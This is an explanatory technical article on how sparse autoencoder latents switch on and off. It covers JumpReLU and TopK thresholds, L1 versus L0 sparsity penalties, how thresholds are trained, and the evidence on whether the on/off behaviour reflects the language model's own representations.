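# Activation thresholds and all-or-nothing features in sparse autoencoders

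## What does it mean for a sparse autoencoder feature to be on or off?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It reconstructs each snapshot of that activity from a handful of active units out of thousands or even a million. Many of the units match something a person can name, such as Arabic text or citations in scientific papers. Researchers use SAEs to find out what a model represents while it processes a text, and sometimes to watch for a particular concept.

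Two widely used designs, JumpReLU and TopK, apply a cut-off to the units. A unit below the cut-off outputs exactly zero, and a unit above it usually has a clearly positive output. Reading zero as "the concept is absent" and any other output as "the concept is present" assumes that the concept is all-or-nothing inside the model. The concept may instead vary smoothly, in which case the on/off behaviour comes from the SAE's cut-off.

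### Concepts as directions

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a small model in which this vector had 512 entries, one per neuron. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so reading the vector entry by entry explains little.

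The linear representation hypothesis proposes directions as the unit instead of neurons. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write the activation vector as a weighted sum:

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_M a_M

Each a is a fixed direction that stands for one concept. Each z is a number that measures, for example, how much the text discusses cats. For any one text, most of the z's are zero.

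M can be much larger than the number of entries in the vector. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks use this room to represent more features than they have dimensions when the features are sparse, meaning rarely active. They called this superposition. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features can still grow exponentially with n when the next layer has to retrieve them by a linear operation.

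Superposition causes interference between features. You can measure how strongly a feature is present by projecting the vector onto the feature's direction, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. If two features' directions overlap, the projection onto one also includes part of the other.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength t, the projections onto the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and setting the negative values to zero recovers the feature exactly. If all three features are active at equal strength, they cancel to the zero vector, so no method can distinguish this case from one where no feature is active. Superposition therefore needs features that are usually zero and a nonlinear step to remove interference,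 but it does not need features limited to two values, because the recovery works for any positive t.

### The parts of a sparse autoencoder

An SAE tries to run this sum backwards, from the vector to the list of active features. Each of its units is called a latent. For latent i, the encoder projects the activation vector onto a learned direction wᵢ and adds a learned constant bᵢ. The result is the pre-activation:

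πᵢ = wᵢ · x + bᵢ

An activation function σ then turns the pre-activation into the latent's output, fᵢ = σ(πᵢ). The original choice, which Bricken and colleagues used, was ReLU: negative numbers become zero and positive numbers pass unchanged. JumpReLU moves the cut-off from zero up to a learned threshold, and TopK keeps only the k largest pre-activations. The decoder multiplies each output by that latent's own direction dᵢ and adds everything up, together with a constant c:

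x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make a loss small over a large sample of activation vectors:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, where S measures how much latent activity the SAE used and the sparsity coefficient λ sets how heavily the loss penalizes it. TopK needs no penalty because it fixes the number of active latents directly. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models with between 16,000 and one million latents and a target of 10 to 150 active latents per token.

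McDougall and colleagues call an SAE's units "latents" to distinguish them from features, the properties that the model itself is supposed to represent. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call the unit a feature and the property a concept. The distinction is needed whichever terms are used, because the units are created by training an SAE, and a unit may capture a property well, badly or not at all.

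The evidence on how often latents capture features is mixed. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests. However, Peng and colleagues found in their atomic-features study that about 70% of the latents in SAEs of roughly 4,000 units had a match in every larger SAE they trained, up to 131,000 units. They used two embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors. A latent that appears at every size probably does follow something in the data. But a match supports only the latent's direction, and the cut-off along that direction could still be arbitrary.

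### A worked example

Consider an example with a two-entry activation vector and an SAE with three latents. To keep the arithmetic short, each latent uses the same direction for encoding and decoding, and all constants are zero. The labels are invented.

- Latent 1, French text: (1, 0)
- Latent 2, food: (0.28, 0.96)
- Latent 3, computer code: (−0.6, −0.8)

Suppose the text is in French and involves neither food nor code, so x is the French direction at strength 2, or (2, 0). The pre-activations are 2 for French, 0.56 for food and −1.2 for code. The 0.56 is interference, caused entirely by the overlap between the food and French directions. Whether it turns the food feature on depends on the activation function.

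| Activation function | Sparse code | Reconstruction | Squared error | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (2, 0.56, 0) | (2.16, 0.54) | 0.31 | 2 |
| ReLU, all encoder constants lowered to −0.56 | (1.44, 0, 0) | (1.44, 0) | 0.31 | 1 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1 | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 | 1 |

With plain ReLU, the false positive remains. Lowering the constants removes it but also reduces the French latent by 0.56. A threshold removes the false positive without changing the French latent. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), which introduced JumpReLU SAEs, used a sketch of this same situation to motivate the design.

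If we add the food concept to the French text at strength 0.4, the vector becomes (2.11, 0.38) and the food latent's pre-activation rises to 0.96, just under the threshold. The JumpReLU code is (2.11, 0, 0), which omits food even though the vector contains it. At strength 0.5, the pre-activation is 1.06 and the code becomes (2.14, 1.06, 0), so a small increase in the concept raises the latent's activation from 0 to 1.06.

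The example also shows why lowering the threshold would not be enough to solve the problem. A text with no French and food at strength 0.56 would give the food latent a pre-activation of 0.56, the same value that interference alone produced in the table. We therefore can't tell a weak concept from interference by looking only at the pre-activation.

### Paying for size or paying for number

The penalty S is commonly either L1, which adds up the sizes of all the outputs, or L0, which counts the latents that are not zero. For the JumpReLU code (2, 0, 0), L1 is 2 and L0 is 1. L0, averaged over tokens, is also the usual measure of how sparse an SAE is.

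Early SAEs used L1 because it works with ordinary gradient training. L0 does not, since a small adjustment to the SAE usually leaves the count unchanged. But L1 charges for strength as well as for activity, and so it pays the SAE to report every active latent as weaker than it is. (It would also pay to halve all the outputs and double the decoder directions, which changes nothing in the reconstruction. Researchers block this by fixing the length of each decoder direction at one.)

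The size of the effect follows from a single latent with a feature of true strength g. Under L1 the best output a minimises (a − g)² + λa, and the minimum lies at a = g − λ/2. The SAE subtracts a constant, and any feature weaker than λ/2 vanishes. With g = 1 and λ = 1 the output is 1/2, the case that Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, use to illustrate what they call shrinkage. Under L0 the same latent has two options. It can report g in full and pay λ, or report zero and accept an error of g². Reporting is cheaper only if g is larger than √λ. With λ = 1:

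| True strength | Best output under L1 | Best output under L0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

In signal processing, these two rules are called soft and hard thresholding, and *AbsTopK* (2025) shows that ReLU corresponds to the soft rule and JumpReLU to the hard one. Both output zero below a cut-off. Just above it, the soft rule's output rises gradually from zero, while the hard rule's output jumps to a nonzero value. In this calculation, the output under L0 is never between 0 and 1, even though g can take any value.

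Shrinkage is large enough to matter in practice. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* reports that L1-trained SAEs for Pythia-70m, a small open language model, produced reconstructions 11% to 16% shorter than the originals in five of the six layers. The shrinkage mostly affected latents that activate often but weakly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) tests for shrinkage more directly by holding the decoder and the set of active latents fixed, then searching for the magnitudes that give the best reconstruction. The magnitudes tended to increase for ReLU SAEs but not for TopK SAEs. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of SAE methods, concludes that activation strengths from an L1-trained SAE systematically understate how much of a feature is present.

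The Gated SAE paper traced the problem to using one encoder both to detect which features are active and to estimate how strong they are. Sparsity requires penalizing detection, but penalizing strength only biases the estimates. Gated SAEs, TopK and JumpReLU all use a hard cut-off to separate the two tasks. This is a good engineering reason for the cut-off, whether or not the model's own features have two distinct states.

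### Three things called "discrete"

Discussions of SAEs use words like "on", "off" and "binary" for three different properties.

Any SAE feature can be called off when its output is zero and on when it isn't, even with a plain ReLU, whose output falls continuously to zero. This discards the magnitude, which some evaluations do on purpose. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reduces latents to zero or one before matching them with human labels, on the grounds that the labels are binary and that sparsity "already acts as a hard concept selector". This is a convention for reading the output, and it is useful if the labels really are yes-or-no.

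A JumpReLU latent with threshold 1 can output 0 or 1.06 but never 0.5. Above the threshold, its output varies in strength. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) points out that this strength can range very widely, so an account of when a latent is active is incomplete until somebody explains the strength or argues that it does not matter. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) removed this range by forcing every output to be zero or one. The latents became easier to interpret, but reconstruction got worse and more uninterpretable latents appeared that were active extremely often. Once the researchers adjusted for frequency, the ordinary graded latents scored slightly better.

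Some properties of a text are close to yes-or-no, and others come in degrees. The headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title", an example from the atomic-features study, either mentions Novak Djokovic or does not, but the victory it describes can be more or less decisive. An SAE works with the values the model assigns, however, and a model could represent even a yes-or-no fact by a graded amount. Elhage and colleagues give a reason to expect graded values. A neuron that matches a template responds more strongly the better the input fits.

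A threshold produces a gap in the output whatever the input, so the gap alone does not show that a latent represents a discrete concept. A textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), makes this inference when it describes JumpReLU latents as having "near-binary on-off feature behavior" and counts this as closer to the "theoretical ideal of discrete semantic features".

An on/off description could still be right for many latents. The sketch in *Jumping Ahead* assumes that pre-activations are high when the feature is active and low when it is not. If they form two such groups with few values in between, a threshold between the groups removes only interference, and the on/off output reflects a division already present in the model. If the pre-activations are instead spread evenly across the threshold, the latent shows artificial discreteness, meaning on/off behaviour in its output that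 the underlying representation does not have. The SAE's output has a gap by construction, since each latent is either zero or above its threshold. It is still unknown how often the model's representation also has a gap, and whether the threshold falls within it.

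## How does a JumpReLU autoencoder learn where to put its thresholds?

A JumpReLU SAE has a separate threshold for each latent, and training adjusts the thresholds together with the other parameters. A threshold rises while the latent's weakest activations improve the reconstruction by less than the sparsity coefficient λ, and falls while they improve it by more. The training objective has no term for separating texts that contain a concept from texts that don't, although a threshold can end up in a gap between them if one exists.

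### Why one bias is not enough

In the French and food example, a ReLU latent could remove interference only by lowering its encoder constant, or bias, which also shrank the correct activations. Multiplying the output by some factor does not undo this shrinkage, and a toy calculation in the Gated SAE paper by Rajamanoharan and colleagues shows why.

They considered one concept, present half of the time, and one fixed encoder direction. When the concept is present, the projection onto this direction is normally distributed with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. When it is absent, interference from other concepts produces projections around 0, with a standard deviation of 1. A ReLU latent with an adjustable scale m outputs m(a − t) for any projection a above t, and zero otherwise. So t is both the threshold for the latent to be active and the zero point for measuring strength.

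| Latent | Active when the concept is absent | Outputs for projections of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, t = 0, m = 1 | 50% | 1.5, 2, 2.5 |
| ReLU, t = 1, m = 1 | 16% | 0.5, 1, 1.5 |
| ReLU, t = 1, m = 2 | 16% | 1, 2, 3 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1 | 16% | 1.5, 2, 2.5 |

Moving t from 0 to 1 removes most of the false positives but subtracts 1 from every output. Doubling the scale corrects the typical output but also doubles the differences around it. JumpReLU avoids this problem because its cut-off is separate from its zero point, so raising the cut-off doesn't change the outputs above it. The remaining 16% comes from the overlap between the two distributions, and no cut-off can remove it without missing more real cases.

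The researchers had not tested this toy model on real activations. Their intuition was that most features are essentially binary, such as whether a text is about basketball, but that a model represents its confidence in them on a continuous scale. If so, a latent's threshold is a cutoff on that scale, and even a yes-or-no concept has a natural cutoff only if the model's confidence is rarely intermediate.

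### Gated SAEs

The Gated SAE was the first of the two designs to separate the jobs. Its encoder makes two calculations for each latent:

gate = 1 if w · x + b_gate > 0, otherwise 0

magnitude = ReLU(eʳ w · x + b_mag)

The latent's output is the product of the two. Both calculations use the same direction w, but each has its own constant, and the learned number r lets their scales differ. Because they share w, a Gated SAE computes the same function as a JumpReLU SAE whose threshold is b_mag − eʳ b_gate. For example, r = 0, b_mag = 0 and b_gate = −1 give a threshold of 1, as in the last row of the table.

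The gate was hard to train because its output is a step function, which has no useful slope. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore applied an L1 penalty to the positive part of the gate's pre-activation. They also added a second reconstruction task, which used these values to reconstruct the activation vector through a frozen copy of the decoder. This task adds about 50% to the computation for each training update. In typical settings, Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as ordinary SAEs to reconstruct activations comparably well.

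The researchers also tested whether this gain came from correcting the magnitudes. They took a trained ReLU SAE, froze its encoder and decoder directions, and learned only a new scale and shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but recovered only a small part of the improvement, so most of the gain must have come from learning better directions. This matters for interpreting thresholds because an SAE can benefit greatly from a cut-off during training even if the cut-off does not mark a boundary in the model.

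### The JumpReLU loss and its missing gradient

JumpReLU SAEs drop the L1 penalty and the second reconstruction task, and learn the threshold θ directly. For a latent with pre-activation π, the function is:

JumpReLU(π) = π if π > θ, otherwise 0

The loss adds the price λ for every active latent:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ H(πᵢ − θᵢ)

H is a step function that equals 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones, so the sum is the number of active latents.

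Ordinary gradient training cannot minimize L0, and it cannot use the reconstruction error to learn the threshold either. If a token's pre-activation is 2.7, moving the threshold from 2 to 2.01 leaves the latent's output at 2.7, so neither term of the loss changes.

The key step in Rajamanoharan and colleagues' JumpReLU paper was to consider the average loss over all tokens. Moving the threshold from 2 to 2.01 switches the latent off for the small share of tokens whose pre-activations lie in between. Each of these tokens saves λ and changes the reconstruction error. The average loss therefore does have a slope:

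d E[loss] / dθ = (E[I | π = θ] − λ) · p(θ)

Here p(θ) is the density of pre-activations at the threshold, which measures how many tokens a small change in the threshold would affect. The expectation E[I | π = θ] is the average increase in squared error from switching the latent off, over tokens whose pre-activation equals the threshold. For each token, I = 2θ d · (x − x̂), where d is the latent's decoder direction. In this formula, x̂ includes half of the latent's contribution at the threshold.

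### Estimating the slope from a batch

A training batch is unlikely to contain a token exactly at the threshold, so the method uses tokens close to it. It applies a straight-through estimator, a standard technique for training through steps. The SAE computes its output with the true step, but the gradient calculation uses an artificial slope instead. Inside a window of width ε centred on θ, the slope with respect to θ is −θ/ε for the JumpReLU output and −1/ε for the step H. Outside the window, both slopes are zero.

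Averaging over a batch of N tokens then gives this estimate:

gradient ≈ (1 / Nε) · Σ (I − λ), summed over tokens with |π − θ| < ε/2

Rajamanoharan and colleagues proved that this is a kernel density estimate of the true slope. Kernel density estimation estimates the density at a point by counting the observations in a window around it. They used a window with sharp edges, and smoother windows gave similar results. In their method, the L0 penalty affects only the thresholds, so only the reconstruction error trains the encoder and decoder directions.

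The width ε, called the bandwidth, has to suit the scale of the data. The researchers first rescaled the activation vectors to a mean squared length of 1, then set both ε and the starting thresholds to 0.001. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), who released more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models in *Gemma Scope*, reported that a large ε gives stable but biased estimates, producing SAEs that are sparse but reconstruct less well, while a small ε makes the estimates so noisy that the thresholds fail to train.

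### Where the threshold settles in an ideal case

The slope is zero when switching the latent off would increase the error by exactly λ. We can find this point by comparing the error with and without the latent. Let r be the part of the activation vector that the other active latents and the decoder's constant leave unexplained, and let d have length 1. For a latent at the threshold, the comparison is:

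error without the latent − error with it = ‖r‖² − ‖r − θd‖² = 2θ(d · r) − θ²

Suppose that the pre-activation is accurate, so that the unexplained part contains the concept at strength θ and d · r = θ. The difference is then θ². Setting it equal to λ gives:

θ = √λ

This cut-off is the same as in the earlier single-latent comparison under L0, so the gradient moves the threshold to the value that minimises the loss. With λ = 4, the threshold is 2, so the SAE outputs 0 for a strength of 1.9 and 2.1 for a strength of 2.1.

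The batch estimate reaches the same balance. For example, with λ = 4 and θ = 2, a token in the window just above the threshold has its latent on and nothing left to explain, so I = 0 and the token contributes −4, which pushes the threshold up. A token in the window just below the threshold has its latent off, and the concept remains unexplained at a strength of about 2, so I = 8 and the token contributes +4, which pushes the threshold down. If the window contains equal numbers of both, the threshold stays where it is.

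This is an idealised derivation, and it relies on several assumptions:

- The decoder direction has length 1 and is perpendicular to those of the other active latents.
- The pre-activation equals the concept's true strength.
- Some tokens have pre-activations near the threshold.
- The window is narrow, λ is constant and training has converged.

Real SAEs satisfy these conditions only approximately. For example, *Gemma Scope* fixed the decoder lengths at 1, but the directions still overlap because of superposition. *AbsTopK* describes the SAE encoder as a single step of an iterative method for finding sparse codes, and notes that more steps would give more accurate codes but require more computation. When directions overlap, a single step leaves some error in the pre-activations.

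In the ideal case, the threshold is √λ, which does not depend on the concept, and λ is the same for every latent. If a concept's strength varies evenly from 0 to 5, an SAE with λ = 4 still cuts the range at 2. An SAE can therefore make a continuous concept look discrete without any error in the optimisation.

If the concept is instead either absent or present at a strength near 5, p(θ) is zero between the two. A threshold there receives no updates, and its exact position doesn't affect the output. The same training rule produces both outcomes, so we cannot tell which one occurred from a learned threshold without also looking at the distribution of pre-activations around it.

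### When the pre-activation is unreliable

The assumption that a pre-activation of θ always indicates the concept is too generous, because interference can produce the same number. Suppose that, among tokens with a pre-activation of θ, a share q contain the concept at strength θ. In the rest, the pre-activation comes entirely from concepts that other latents already reconstruct, so d · r = 0. Switching the latent off then increases the error by θ² for the real cases and reduces it by θ² for the false ones. The average has to equal λ:

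qθ² − (1 − q)θ² = θ²(2q − 1) = λ

The threshold is now √(λ / (2q − 1)). With λ = 4, it rises from 2 to 2.24 if q is 0.9, to 2.83 if q is 0.75 and to 4.47 if q is 0.6. If q is 0.5 or less, no threshold satisfies the condition, because the latent would do at least as much harm as good.

In practice q depends on θ, because a higher pre-activation is usually stronger evidence for the concept. It also depends on how common the concept is. We can see the effect by applying the condition to the two distributions in the Gated SAE toy model, with λ = 1:

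| Share of tokens that contain the concept | q at the threshold | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.74 | 1.43 |
| 25% | 0.68 | 1.66 |
| 10% | 0.62 | 2.01 |
| 1% | never above 0.23 | none |

The concept and the interference have the same strength in every row, and only the concept's frequency changes. At 10%, the threshold has reached the middle of the concept's own distribution, so the latent misses about half of the concept's occurrences. At 1%, interference is more common than the concept at every pre-activation, and the threshold rises until the latent is never active. The toy model exaggerates the problem by fixing the encoder direction, whereas a real SAE can learn a direction that picks up less interference. But in general, when the penalty per active latent is fixed, a rarer concept needs a higher pre-activation to activate its latent.

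### Rare latents get few updates

Rarity also affects how well training can find the right threshold, because only tokens inside the window contribute to the estimate. Suppose that a concept's pre-activations are spread evenly over a range of width 0.1 that includes the threshold, and ignore interference. With ε = 0.001, about one occurrence in a hundred falls inside the window. In the original setup of 4,096 tokens per batch and 8 billion tokens in total, this gives:

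| Frequency of the concept | Tokens in the window per batch | Tokens in the window over the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 tokens | 0.41 | 800,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 tokens | 0.0004 | 800 |

A latent for the rarer concept would get an informative token about once every 2,400 batches. Interference adds more tokens to the window, especially early in training, when the thresholds are close to zero, and those tokens push the threshold up. The final threshold of a rare latent may therefore depend more on the interference it excludes than on the concept it represents.

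Thresholds can also lag behind changes in the rest of the SAE. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) added random noise to the pre-activations of JumpReLU SAEs trained towards an L0 of 256. At the two noisiest settings, L0 fell to 122 and 203 because the noise pushed pre-activations below the thresholds faster than training could lower the thresholds. At another noise level, L0 overshot the target by 30%. These runs show that trained thresholds can differ from the ones the loss is meant to produce, but they don't measure the lag in an ordinary run, because they used artificial noise and a penalty on the distance from the target L0.

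### The original comparison

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested the method on the language model Gemma 2 9B. They trained JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, at three layers and three positions within each layer. To measure fidelity, they replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and recorded how much worse the model became at predicting text. At equal sparsity, JumpReLU SAEs consistently did better than Gated SAEs. They matched TopK SAEs and often did slightly better.

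Five people then rated whether latents mostly followed a single concept, without knowing which design each latent came from. Each person rated one latent from each of 81 SAEs, for a total of 405 ratings. The three designs received similar ratings. In an automated test, Google's Gemini Flash model wrote a description of each latent and used it to predict the latent's activations. JumpReLU SAEs scored slightly higher than Gated ones on average. An untrained JumpReLU SAE with random directions scored much lower, but clearly above zero.

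These results support JumpReLU as a way to get good reconstructions from few latents, but they provide little evidence about whether the thresholds are in the right places. The raters saw examples on which a latent was active, so they could not notice cases that the threshold had cut off. The fidelity test measures such omissions only by their effect on the model's predictions, so a weak but important concept could be missing without much effect on the average.

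JumpReLU and TopK SAEs also had more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did. These latents tended to be harder to interpret, though they made up less than 0.06% of the total, or fewer than 80 latents in each SAE.

Later work suggests that high-frequency latents are not simply errors. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that most of them come in pairs that point in opposite directions and are never active together. The individual latents change when training starts from different random values, but the space they span stays much the same. We would expect this pattern if the model represents a quantity that is nearly always present and can be positive or negative. A JumpReLU latent cannot output negative numbers, so the SAE needs one latent for each sign.

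The newer Gemma Scope 2 SAEs were trained with an extra penalty on frequent latents, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that it prevented such latents from forming. If the pairs do follow a real quantity, this penalty forces the SAE to represent that quantity another way or leave it out. McDougall and colleagues also replaced the fixed penalty of λ per active latent with a penalty on the squared difference between the number of active latents and a target. The penalty for one more active latent then depends on how many are already active, so the √λ result does not apply to these SAEs without changes.

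### Anthropic's 2025 variant

In *Circuits Updates*, Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) described a different way to train the same activation function. They presented it as a starting point for other groups and said they had not extensively tested the individual choices, so it is hard to tell which change matters most.

One change replaces the count of active latents in the loss with a penalty of λ · tanh(4f‖d‖) for each latent, where f is the latent's output and ‖d‖ is the length of its decoder direction. The tanh function rises steeply from 0 and levels off at 1. With a decoder direction of length 1, an output of 0.1 adds 0.38λ to the loss, an output of 0.5 adds 0.96λ, and an output of 1 adds almost exactly λ. Strong activations therefore receive a nearly fixed penalty, as under L0, while very weak ones receive a smaller penalty.

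The gradient from the straight-through estimator also reaches all the SAE's parameters, so the encoder can learn to produce fewer pre-activations above the thresholds. In the original method, an SAE could become sparser only by moving its thresholds.

The window is also much wider, with ε = 2, though the raw numbers are not comparable because the two recipes scale their data differently. Anthropic's vectors have an average length of √n, where n is the number of entries. For a vector with 4,096 entries, a window of 2 corresponds to about 0.03 on the original scale, roughly 30 times the original width, so many more tokens contribute to each update, including some that are far from the threshold. The √λ derivation assumes a narrow window and a penalty that does not depend on the output, so it should not be used to predict thresholds under this recipe.

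A last addition, the pre-activation loss, deals with latents that are never active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, write it as:

λ_P · Σ ReLU(θᵢ − πᵢ) · ‖dᵢ‖

On every token where a latent is off, this term pushes the latent's threshold down and its pre-activation up. Its weight is tiny (λ_P = 0.000003), but it acts often enough to give rare latents the steady signal that the window does not provide. Conerly and colleagues found it extremely helpful for reducing the number of dead latents. However, the push is the same whether or not the token contains the concept, so it can keep a latent in use without helping to locate the point where the concept begins.

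### How others have used the two recipes

Anthropic's recipe has not replaced the original. McDougall and colleagues kept the original estimator and its bandwidth of 0.001 for Gemma Scope 2. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also trains thresholds with a bandwidth-based method, for SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of synthetic activations with known features, follows the original procedure but raises both the starting threshold and the bandwidth to 1.0, because the original settings do not work well on its data.

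The most detailed evidence for Anthropic's version comes from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who used it to train SAEs on the small model Gemma-2-2b. They compared these with BatchTopK SAEs, which apply a single cut-off to all latents. Their test was sparse probing, which measures how well a few latents can predict a label such as the topic of a text. The two designs performed similarly when few latents were active, but the JumpReLU SAEs did much better when many were. They suspect this is because each JumpReLU latent can keep its own threshold, whereas a shared cut-off can be too high for some latents and too low for others.

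They also trained JumpReLU SAEs on artificial data with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of the sparsity coefficient λ. They credited Anthropic's training method for this, but the data probably helped, because the features were perpendicular to each other and an absent feature had a strength of exactly zero. If most present features were well above zero, few pre-activations would fall between the absent and present features, and a threshold in that gap would barely move when λ changed. If L0 also stayed level for SAEs trained on a language model's activations, that would be evidence that the model's features have a similar gap between off and on. If the features varied smoothly through the threshold, L0 should change steadily with λ.

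## How do TopK and BatchTopK decide which features are on?

TopK ranks the pre-activations for each token and keeps the k largest, so whether a latent is on also depends on how strongly other latents respond. Unlike JumpReLU, it has no learned thresholds. BatchTopK ranks pre-activations from many tokens together during training, then uses one fixed threshold for all latents after training.

### TopK step by step

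Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced the method for images. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* applied it to language models, with up to 16 million latents for GPT-4. Training repeats four steps:

1. The encoder computes every latent's pre-activation.
2. The SAE leaves the k largest unchanged and sets the rest to zero.
3. The decoder reconstructs the activation vector from those k latents.
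4. The gradient of the reconstruction error updates the SAE, passing only through the k latents that survived.

The GPT-4 version also applied a ReLU after the selection, which made no visible difference because the k largest pre-activations were almost always positive. But *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) found that in other SAEs the k-th largest pre-activation is often negative when k is large, in which case fewer than k latents are active.

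If π(j) is the j-th largest pre-activation for a token, TopK gives the same output as JumpReLU with any threshold θ in this range:

π(k+1) ≤ θ < π(k)

Makhzani and Frey noted that a program can select the top k units by adjusting a threshold until only k remain. TopK therefore has a threshold, but all latents share it and it changes with every token.

### A concept that stays while its latent turns off

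Suppose an SAE with k = 2 processes three French texts. The pre-activations are invented. The law direction is perpendicular to the others, so adding a legal topic changes only the law latent's pre-activation.

| Text | French | Food | Law | Range of θ | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant review | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.9 | French, food |
| The same review, mentioning a lawsuit | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.9 to 1.4 | French, law |
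| Weather report | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.1 | French, food |

The food latent's pre-activation is 0.9 in both reviews, but its output falls from 0.9 to 0 when the lawsuit appears. In the weather report, interference of 0.1 turns it on. No fixed threshold could produce these outputs, because it would have to let 0.1 through and block 0.9.

The model represents food equally strongly in both reviews, but the latent still switches off. This on/off behaviour therefore has a different source from a threshold applied to a graded concept.

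TopK's choice to drop food rather than law is reasonable. In the previous section's ideal case, dropping an activation adds its square to the squared error, which is 0.81 for food and 1.96 for law. The problem is that TopK has to drop one of them.

### Too many latents or too few

A fixed k causes two errors, which *SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) describes as noise on simple inputs and missing structure on complex ones. The weather report is an example of the first and the lawsuit review of the second. The special marker that opens every sequence is an extreme case of the first error. The model has read no text at that point, but a TopK SAE with k = 32 still activates 32 latents.

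TopK also applies no penalty to the k latents it keeps on, which may encourage latents that help a little on many tokens. *Comparing TopK and Gated SAEs to standard SAEs* (Cunningham and Conerly, 2024) found 54 latents active on more than 1% of tokens in a TopK SAE with k = 20. A Gated SAE had 8, although it activated more latents per token (37 on average). With k = 100, dozens of TopK latents were active on more than 10% of tokens, and most of them seemed uninterpretable.

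A fixed k also limits how an SAE can represent an added concept. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, consider changing "shovel" to "yellow shovel". Ideally, the latents for the shovel would stay on and those for yellow would turn on too. But if k latents are already active, at least one must turn off to make room for a new one, so Bolik and colleagues call the ideal result "structurally unattainable" for TopK. Losing a latent harms the code if it represented the shovel, but improves the code if it was active only through interference.

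Makhzani and Frey proved a condition under which TopK selects exactly the right latents. Suppose that the vector is a sum of exactly k features, the encoder uses the features' own directions, and each direction has length 1. If z₁ is the strength of the strongest feature, z_k that of the weakest, and μ the largest overlap between any two directions, TopK finds all k features whenever:

kμ ≤ z_k / (2z₁)

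With k = 32 and equally strong features, this allows overlaps of up to 1/64, or about 0.016. If the weakest feature is a tenth as strong as the strongest, the limit falls to 0.0016. TopK can still succeed with larger overlaps, but the guarantee is much weaker for a faint feature that appears alongside strong ones.

### How easily latents lose their places

To measure the effect of small changes in the input, Huang and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on the small language model GPT-2, had GPT-4o paraphrase short texts, and checked whether the latents active on the original stayed active on the paraphrase. They also recorded the margin, the gap between the k-th and (k+1)-th largest pre-activations. The table gives averages over three SAE sizes. "Rare" latents are those active on 0.5% to 5% of a separate sample.

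| k | Rare latents that stayed active | Texts with a margin below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% | 10% |
| 64 | 59.1% | 27% |
| 128 | 49.7% | 54% |

A larger k may not protect rare latents. It lets more latents turn on, but it also lowers the cut-off to where pre-activations are closer together, so a slight rewording can change their order. Reconstruction, the usual measure of quality, improved as k grew, so it would not reveal this problem. Common latents were much more stable than rare ones.

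The selected latents closest to the cut-off were the most likely to drop out on the paraphrase. In the nearest eighth, 94.1% dropped out, compared with 0.6% in the farthest. This alone doesn't show that competition was responsible, because a latent just above a fixed threshold would also be easy to switch off. Some of the selected latents near the cut-off also had negative pre-activations, so they were never active.

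The test may exaggerate the problem for ordinary use. The SAEs learned to reconstruct single tokens, but the researchers tested them on averages over whole texts, which probably mix more concepts. Some latents may also respond to particular words, and these should turn off when a paraphrase removes those words.

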